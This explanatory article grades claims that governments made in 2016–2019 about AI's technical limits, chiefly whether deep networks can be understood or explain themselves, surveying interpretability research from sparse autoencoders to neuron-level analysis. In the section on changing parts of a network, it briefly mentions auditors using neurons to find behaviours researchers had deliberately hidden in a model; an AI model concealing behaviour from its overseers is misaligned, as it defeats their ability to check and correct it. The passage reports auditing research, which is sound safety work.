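# How the claims governments made about AI's technical limits in 2016–2019 held up

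## What did governments say about the limits of AI in 2016–2019?

Between 2016 and 2019, governments and their advisers in the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union published strategies and reports on artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make computers do things people do by thinking. Most of their pages deal with money, jobs, ethics and national advantage. But they also told ministers and officials what the technology could and could not do, including whether anyone could find out how a program had arrived at its answer, whether better data would cure its faults, and how close it was to human ability. These claims came with advice on what to fund, what to regulate and what to leave for later, so it matters whether they were right.

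Governments made these claims early in the current wave of AI. A technique called deep learning had started to overtake older methods around 2010, and programs that converse on almost any subject, such as ChatGPT, were several years off. In the major AI event of 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

### How technical claims got into the documents

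The American documents came out of the summer of 2016. In May the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, announced a series of public workshops on AI. In June it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a public call for written comments. Anyone could respond by web form, fax or post until 22 July, in no more than 2,000 words.

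The call drew 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016), two officials in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, released them on 6 September and described the senders as individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organisations and industry. The office's collection, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is very uneven. It opens with a careful essay by Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind on using deep learning to detect breakdowns in city systems. A few pages later, one respondent welcomes "our new arificial overlords", another recommends "Clarke's three laws" (the laws of robotics are Isaac Asimov's), and a truck driver warns that AI research will automate the job away. One person sent three of the first seventeen responses and one student's comment appears twice, so there were fewer than 161 respondents.

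Some comments did make technical claims. Daniel Bryant, a software engineer, called machine learning "the literal embodiment of garbage in, garbage out" and complained that PDFs deprived AI of usable data. Organisations tended to base policy advice on the state of the technology, but their advice differed. The Mercatus Center's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at George Mason University, described AI as at a "nascent stage" and asked the government for prudence and patience. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a comment from a digital rights group, gave the opposite advice, arguing that the technology would spread rapidly and so "the government must act quickly".

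The workshops ran from May to July in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Some of the groups involved also responded to the request for information, including the Computing Community Consortium (2016), which had co-sponsored the Washington workshop.

On 12 October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the White House report) by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. A subcommittee with members from about twenty departments and agencies wrote it, co-chaired by Ed Felten of the White House and Michael Garris of the standards institute NIST. Public comments most clearly influenced the chapter on regulation, where the council cited a general consensus among commenters that broad regulation of AI research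 or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". On technical matters the council relied more on research papers, a Stanford panel's study of AI in 2030 and, in places, a primer from a venture capital firm. In a characteristic claim, the council wrote that with machine learning it is "typically not possible to extract or generate a straightforward explanation" of why a trained model works.

The same day, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, released a companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) (the Strategic Plan). Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research fund IARPA, led the task force that wrote it. The task force listed the request for information among its inputs, along with federal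 agencies, public meetings and published research. Its job was to set priorities for federal AI research money, about $1.1 billion in 2015 for unclassified work. Listing what AI could not yet do is a natural way to argue for research. The Strategic Plan says, for example, that image recognition systems "rely on significant human effort to label the answers to thousands of examples", while most people can learn from a few.

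NITRD revised the plan three years later. It asked for comments in September 2018 and posted them with a notice that they did not represent the government's views (NITRD, 2018). In February 2019 the president signed an executive order on AI, which the NITRD page for *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) presents as the background to the update. The new edition came out that June. It kept most of the 2016 text and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between government and companies, according to a government summary in NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020).

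JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) was the most technical of the American documents. JASON is an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, largely on defence, and the Defense Department's research office commissioned the study. The panel heard seventeen briefers over three days in June and July 2016, nine from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company, but took sole responsibility for the findings. The sponsor asked four questions, mostly about whether the science existed for machines with general intelligence, and JASON answered the first, "Generally speaking, no." The kind of claim the panel is best known for is much stronger than the White House's. It wrote that the mass of numbers inside a deep network makes it "impossible to really understand exactly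 how the network does what it does".

These three documents are less independent than they look. Parker, who co-led the task force behind the Strategic Plan, and John Launchbury of the defence research agency DARPA, who was a member of it, both briefed JASON. Both White House documents use the same cancer study, in which a program misread 7.5% of lymph node images, a pathologist misread 3.5%, and the two together misread 0.5%. Where the documents agree, they may be drawing on the same few people and papers, so their agreement adds less support than agreement among three separate inquiries would.

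Government reports could also change the meaning of the figures they cited. In the White House report, the council described a well-known image recognition test on which the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with 5% for people. JASON gave almost the same numbers, citing a magazine article, but attributed them to image captioning, a harder task that requires writing a sentence about a picture. Officials who read only JASON's version would have overestimated what the programs could do.

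### The documents from other governments

In France the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave the job to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani worked with a small team that included a senior computer scientist, an engineer from the defence procurement agency and staff of the French Digital Council. The mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, according to Villani's online edition of the report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, which the team gave to the government that month. On technical limits, Villani treated explaining machine learning systems as a real scientific problem, with a tension between wanting explanations and wanting performance. The team was more confident about what the state would need. It predicted that the state would need to master AI, according to *Villani's Report* (2018), an analysis by the French foreign policy institute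 IRIS.

In Britain, the House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. The law firm Covington counted 280 witnesses over nine months, from government, universities and industry. The committee accepted that some uses of AI with a substantial effect on people's lives might have to wait, because deep networks could not yet produce thorough explanations of their decisions.

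China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is more about targets than limits. The council wanted major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025 and world leadership by 2030. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The experts asked for AI whose decisions people could trace and explain, but conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In August 2019 NIST published a plan for federal work on AI standards. Its staff agreed that standards should cover ethical and social concerns, but were unsure whether the science was ready to support such standards.

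### How a deep network learns

Nearly all of these claims concern one kind of program, so it helps to know how it works. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output, a, goes on to units in the next layer. In a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category. Of the layers between, the earlier ones respond to simple patterns and the later ones to combinations of those patterns. The function f must have a bend in it because, as JASON explained, the whole stack of layers could otherwise do no more than a single layer can. A common choice of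 f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. In the White House report, the council compared them to adjustable knobs on the front of a box and said there were "often hundreds of millions or more". Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. In 2016 training usually needed labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. The council gave the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past attempts and labels each one, in hindsight, as fraudulent or not. The program then finds a rule that separates the two.

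Training begins with random parameters. The program runs an example through the network and uses an error function to measure the gap between the output and the label. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Suppose a unit has one input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and a bias fixed at zero. Its output is 1, but the correct answer is 3. A common error function is half the square of the difference, which here is ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the error drops to 0.72.

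In a network with many layers, the program calculates these slopes for the last layer first, then uses them to get the slopes for the layer before, and so on back to the start, which is why the method is called back-propagation. In practice, it averages the corrections over small batches of a few dozen examples and goes through the entire collection several dozen times. The calculation is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do quickly. According to JASON, the basic ideas were in place by the 1980s, but it took more than twenty years to get chips fast enough and labelled collections large enough to make them useful.

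A network could memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples it has not seen. They divide the data at random into three parts. They train on the first, use the second to check progress and adjust settings such as the learning rate, and keep the third, the test set, until the end. A good score on the test set shows that the network can handle new cases, provided they resemble the original data. JASON warned the Defense Department that the data may not represent the real world well enough, and that an overall error rate hides how much worse some errors are than others.

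Two features of this process explain much of what governments wrote. A trained network's knowledge is stored in parameters whose values nobody chose, so its errors can't be traced to a line of code. The evidence that the network works is statistical, consisting of a score on a sample.

### Narrow and general AI

The documents also rely on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or a board game. The Strategic Plan's examples were AlphaGo, which outplayed the best Go players, and IBM's Watson, which beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Using either on a wider range of problems would have taken, in the task force's words, "a significant re-engineering effort".

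The American writers agreed that general AI did not exist and put it decades away, but they defined it slightly differently. In the White House report, the council defined it as behaviour "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". JASON also described a system that could perform any task a person can, but added that it would sustain long-term goals and intentions of its own. A system could meet the council's definition but not JASON's, so whether general AI has arrived can depend on which definition is used.

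### Sorting and grading the claims

The claims these documents make about the limits of AI fall into five types, and the evidence that would refute a claim depends on its type.

| Type | Example | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description: how things are now | Complex scenes with overlapping objects easily confuse most machine vision systems (Strategic Plan) | Evidence from the time that things were otherwise |
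| Impossibility: it cannot be done | "the response of the network to all possible inputs is unknowable" (JASON) | One clear case of someone doing it |
| Forecast: what will happen, and by when | AI with broad, human-level intelligence is very unlikely within 20 years (White House report) | Events before the date |
| Remedy: this will fix it | Where developers can foresee a serious mistake, extra training data will prevent it (JASON) | The fault remains after people apply the fix |
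| Policy inference: so government should act, or wait | AI needs data to learn from, so federal agencies should release more of theirs (White House report) | The advice does not follow, even if the premise is true |

Claims that something is impossible are the riskiest to make, because a single success refutes them, while ten years of failure only makes them more plausible. Policy inferences can go wrong less obviously. The Mercatus Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology both started from the fact that AI was new, which nobody disputed, and reached opposite conclusions. At least one of them needed a further premise, perhaps about how harmful a late response would be, so checking the technical claim alone will not settle who was right.

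The six grades are these:

- Held: the claim was right when its authors made it, and it still stands.
- Held, then overtaken: it was right at the time, and later work has changed the facts.
- Partly held: one part of the claim, or one reading of it, survives and another does not.
- Wrong: the evidence contradicts it, either at the time or, for forecasts, remedies and impossibilities, afterwards.
- Not yet due: it is a forecast whose date lies ahead and which events have not already settled.
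- Too vague to score: no evidence could count clearly for or against it.

Each of the sections that follow ends with its grade. Two rules keep the grading fair.

The first rule is to judge a claim by its own wording and date, including whether it was hedged. In its executive summary, JASON called deep learning weak on reliability and similar engineering qualities "in its current state of development". In the fourth chapter, where it gave its reasons, it headed the discussion with "may be" but then wrote "impossible" and "unknowable" with no time limit. The summary therefore describes deep learning as of 2017, while the chapter makes a claim about what can ever be done. It would be unfair to judge the summary by that stronger claim, and too generous to read the summary's hedge into the chapter.

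The second rule is that a description that was true in 2016 still counts as correct if AI later improved. JASON's report includes a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player, and the panel wrote that no machine of the day could answer or discuss whether a passer-by was going to put money in the player's tip bag. That was correct at the time, though anyone can now discuss such a picture with a chatbot. The panel's claim about what could happen later also held. It wrote that it was "by no means impossible" that a large enough collection of data on human activity would one day let deep learning discuss the question.

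## Was it impossible to understand what a deep network does inside?

The two American reports that addressed this question gave different answers. JASON said it was impossible to understand exactly how a deep network works because of its "un-transparent mass of coefficients". The National Science and Technology Council had written three months earlier, in the White House report, that "everything about the decision procedure is known with mathematical precision", but that there might be too much information to interpret clearly.

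Both statements start from the fact that a developer can print out every parameter of a trained network, but nobody can make sense of the printout. The council compared this with human judgement. When people can't say why a decision felt right, some of the information about how they reached it is missing, whereas with a trained network all the information is available but there is too much of it to understand.

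The council mostly described the state of things in 2016, and it hedged by saying that there "may be" too much information and that a straightforward explanation is "typically" not possible, so a single success would not refute its statement. JASON's sentence has no date and allows no exceptions, so it is a claim of impossibility.

The panel argued that understanding the inside of a deep network was impossible because a network has millions or billions of parameters, whose values depend on the training data, the order in which the program processes the data and the training method. Two networks trained for the same job therefore end up with different parameter values. These points about parameters are true, but they don't show that nobody can understand either network. Two compilers can turn one program into different machine code, and a patient engineer can still work out what each version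 does.

Seven years later the AI company Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described the problem much as the White House had. Its researchers wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it produced the behaviour they saw. By then they had begun to break networks down into components they could understand.

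### More concepts than neurons

This work belongs to interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a text. They also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together perform a task. In an image network, for example, features for wheels and windows might feed into a feature for cars.

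The obvious place to look for a feature is a single unit, or neuron. Researchers ran thousands of inputs through a network, noted which ones made the neuron fire (produce a large output) and looked for what those inputs had in common. Often they seemed unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

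The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. Suppose two neurons represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the neurons output 1 and 0. To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies each output by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the results. That gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then leaves only the first feature.

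If the first two features are present together, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives 0.5 for each, which is half the true strength. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Most pairs rarely do. For example, very little text is both a web request and in Korean.

A neuron can have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues worked through an example in which a network has one on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. They measured error as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right word. If the neuron fires only for A, the right word gets a probability of 1 in A and 1/3 in the other situations, so the average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the right word always gets a probability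 of 1/2, so the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This result persuaded the researchers that they could not get neurons with single meanings by designing the network differently, and that they would have to separate the meanings in ordinary networks after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. JASON had explained ordinary autoencoders in its own report, as networks that learn to reproduce their input and are useful for cleaning up images. The sparse kind takes as its input the outputs of one layer of the network under study. It approximates that list of numbers, x, as a sum of feature directions:

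x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on this input. A single layer of units calculates the strengths and sets any negative ones to zero. There are usually more features than neurons, so many different sums would fit, and the training objective has to choose among them:

error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

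The first term is the squared difference between the real outputs, x, and the reconstruction, x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which penalizes every active feature so that the autoencoder learns to represent each input with only a few. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity, and examined one set of 4,096 features closely. They argued that the typical feature made sense to a human reader, and that several features did not correspond to any single neuron.

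They also acknowledged that they had looked for a single number, comparable to an error rate, that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. They took no position on whether a network really consists of such features or the features are just a convenient description of it.

### Tracing one output

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from a question to an answer, so researchers trace the route for one prompt at a time. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a version of this method for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It replaces every part of the model with a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to turn the part's input into its output using sparse features. In the parts that determine which earlier words matter for the current one, only about 10 to 20 features are active for each token (a word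 or a piece of one).

With so few active features, it becomes practical to calculate how much each one affects the next. Each feature adds its direction to a running list of numbers, and later features read that list. If feature i has strength aᵢ and output direction dᵢ, and feature j reads along direction eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The researcher starts from the predicted word, works backwards and drops the weak links. What remains is an attribution graph, a diagram of weighted arrows that lead from the words of the prompt to the answer. It explains one output on one prompt, and another prompt needs a new graph.

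The replacement parts only approximate the model, so a graph that describes them correctly can still be wrong about the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features did.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how one neuron contributes to an answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Shone and Dunlap did the research as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One of their prompts was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

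The model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to the list. Late in the network, in layer 28, neuron 2760 takes two weighted sums of the list, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is

a = u × g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

When g is strongly negative, the result is close to zero and the gate is shut. When g is large and positive, the result is close to u × g. The neuron then adds a × w to the list, where w is a set of numbers that stays the same for every prompt.

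For this neuron, the activation is negative whenever the gate is open. With the made-up values g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −5.7, so the neuron adds −5.7w. At the end of the network, the model compares the finished list with every token in its vocabulary. Shone and Dunlap worked out that the neuron's contribution raises the probability of "John".

The same neuron also adds "John" when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, since hacking tools and scripture have little in common. An automated description of when it fires doesn't include the name, even though adding "John" is the neuron's one clear effect on the output.

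### Changing a part and watching what happens

An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test it by interfering with the network. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, sets out three requirements for claiming to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify the concept, evidence that it helps cause the answer rather than just accompanying it, and evidence that it plays the same role in other contexts.

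The most famous test of whether a feature causes a model's behavior became a public demonstration. Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level in a version of Claude, according to *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The chatbot then kept bringing up the bridge. If the feature had merely been correlated with mentions of the bridge, turning it up would not have had that effect.

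Shone and Dunlap ran such tests on neurons, switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested practical uses and found that adjusting neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

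These results are hard to reconcile with JASON's claim. People can now find a part of a large network, say what it does, and correctly predict what will happen if they change it.

### How much do the explanations cover?

Explaining single parts of a network reveals little about the rest, and in 2025 confidence in the tools fell. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compared the field with a notorious brain-scanning study from 2009. Researchers had put a dead salmon in a scanner and shown it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis showed activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the fact that some would succeed by chance.

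Some interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Some features in trained networks clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores often can't show whether a particular autoencoder has found them. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. The failures of these methods don't vindicate JASON's claim, because a faulty method does not prove that no method can work. But a readable list of features is weak evidence of understanding until someone has tested the features.

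Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. Then, in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year and would work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress by results.

Newer tools also capture only part of a model's activity. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the J-lens, the method Shone and Dunlap used to read the "John" neuron, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee and colleagues described as sitting on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quoted them as saying that the J-lens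 accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In Viswanath's own experiments on another model, the rest of the activity also affected behaviour, even when the model answered that nothing was there.

### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had taken a wrong turn. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, an image network seemed to spread its car feature across unrelated dog neurons and recover it later in the network. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so no car feature was hidden there. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars also has a simple explanation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* story. It responds to a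 V shape that both have.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons grow by branching. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Cammarata calls the new version the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

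For language models, Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and counts them separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the analyst includes.

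Shone and Dunlap's results support part of this. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times would not be counted.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) contains Goodfire's fullest measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its neurons among many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The use of random text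 makes this a fairly easy test, since a wrong description could pass by being roughly on topic.

A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with values guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. That doesn't mean people understand 73% of the neuron, let alone of the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

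A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
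| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total (in Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%). The model that Goodfire had tested also looked less sparse when the test included an expert that handles every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left out. The model then needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire had kept.

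This matters for the White House claim, which was about quantity. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person spending one second on each of the 286,000 would need more than three days to get through a single token. Goodfire already uses AI agents to do the reading, but people then have to rely on a summary.

Others doubt that the essay settles much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are estimates of different things. One can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

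Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects networks to pack extra features into the running list that passes between layers, where space is short, but not into the neurons themselves, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the numbers that connect them remain hard to read.

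### Understanding, predicting and guaranteeing

The JASON panel wrote that nobody can understand the network and "thus" its response to all possible inputs is unknowable. But understanding part of a network, predicting what the network will do and guaranteeing what it will do are separate achievements, and progress on them has been very uneven.

Researchers have made the most progress in understanding parts of networks. JASON's claim could still be defended, because it was about the whole network and nobody has explained all of a large language model exactly. But the panel's reason was the sheer number of parameters, which should also have prevented people from explaining single neurons, and it did not. People have still explained only a little of how the largest models work, but that describes the present and is closer to what the White House report had said.

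A description of a neuron can predict when that neuron will fire, but not what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) distinguishes explaining a problem that has already appeared from anticipating one. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' private models.

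On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks to safety work that could pay off within 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. He gave urgency as the reason, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and did not call full understanding impossible. Still, the White House report's warning that even the best models "can fail in unpredictable ways" remains accurate, as does JASON's remark that people had very little intuition for how networks fail.

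A guarantee about a network's behaviour has to cover every input, and there are far too many inputs to test. JASON's example was a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which is three million numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are 256 to the power of three million possible pictures, a figure more than seven million digits long. Running the network shows its response to any one picture, but nobody can run it on all of them. A guarantee would therefore need a mathematical proof, which does not require knowing what each neuron means. Such a proof is easy for a network of one or two units, so "unknowable" was too strong as a statement about deep learning in general, though it still holds for a full account of how a large network responds to every input.

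| | JASON report | White House report |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a part of a network | Wrong | Held, then overtaken |
| Predicting behaviour in new cases | Held | Held |
| Guaranteeing behaviour on every input | Partly held | No claim to grade |

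## Could AI systems be made to explain their own decisions?

The Strategic Plan said that many AI methods, including deep learning, were opaque to users, "with few existing mechanisms for explaining their results". It described this as a particular problem in healthcare, where doctors have to justify a diagnosis. Some older techniques, such as decision trees, had explanations built in but were "generally less accurate". The National Science and Technology Council therefore asked researchers for systems that were transparent and "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results". HealthExec's *8 AI strategies the White House plans to pursue, push* reported that the 2019 update repeated the request.

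In response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's call for comments, Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of MIT wrote that nobody should deploy an autonomous agent that could affect others' welfare unless it could tell "a coherent story about the reasons for its decisions or actions". They wrote that people must be able to understand the story and challenge it, as a lawyer challenges a witness. If the story was a poor justification, developers must be able to change the agent so that it could not justify a similar action in a similar way again.

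Winston and Sussman thought deep learning failed this test because it offered "no coherent stories, only a set of numerical weights". They did not demand a reason for every step. A person can't justify the perception that a room smells of gas, but can explain that they woke everyone up because the smell made them fear an explosion. Winston and Sussman hoped to combine networks that perceive with programs that reason in symbols and record which assumptions each conclusion rests on.

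### Did readable models have to be less accurate?

A decision tree is a series of questions, usually with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a program has the records of ten patients, five of whom have an infection. It tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates the sick from the well. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is

1 − p² − q²

where p is the share of sick patients and q the share of well ones. The ten patients together score 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the program asks whether the temperature is above 38°C, it might get one group with four sick patients and one well, and another with one sick and four well. Each group then scores 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. If no other question gives a lower score, this one goes at the top of the tree, and the program repeats the search within each group.

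The task force was right about single decision trees. The answers that lead to a tree's prediction explain it completely, because the program did nothing else. However, a tree with only a few questions draws crude boundaries, so patients with temperatures of 37.9°C and 38.1°C may get opposite predictions. Averaging hundreds of trees usually improves accuracy, but nobody can read the result.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the wider idea that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. She reprinted a chart of this trade-off from a US defence agency's research programme and pointed out that it was not based on any particular data. One of her counterexamples was a simple rule about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have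 used to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Rudin also argued that on many problems, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Someone still has to find that simple model, if one exists, and according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, most people who use machine learning never try. If so, the belief in a trade-off could survive for years without anyone testing it.

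Later evidence supports Rudin where the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty such datasets. An additive model makes its prediction by adding up one curve for each column:

prediction = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(earlier offences) + …

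A reader can plot each curve and see exactly how a change in age affects the result. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Pictures and text are harder because a single pixel or letter means little until the model combines it with others. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier that adds up separate contributions from patches of the picture, so a user can see how much each patch counted. This design reduces accuracy somewhat, and it doesn't show how the model interpreted each patch. For open-ended writing and conversation, nobody has a decision tree or set of curves that performs nearly as well as a large language model. The Strategic Plan's generalisation therefore held for the programs that went on to matter most, but it was poor guidance for courts and banks working with tabular data.

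### Explanations added afterwards

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add something that explains it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had begun to pursue this before the Strategic Plan appeared. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), came out on 10 August, and Gunning (2016) presented the plan to possible bidders the next day in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA would fund new models, interfaces that present explanations, and psychological research on what makes an explanation useful. Teams would test their systems on data analysis and autonomous machines. The chart Rudin criticised came from this programme, although the programme covered models with built-in explanations as well as added ones.

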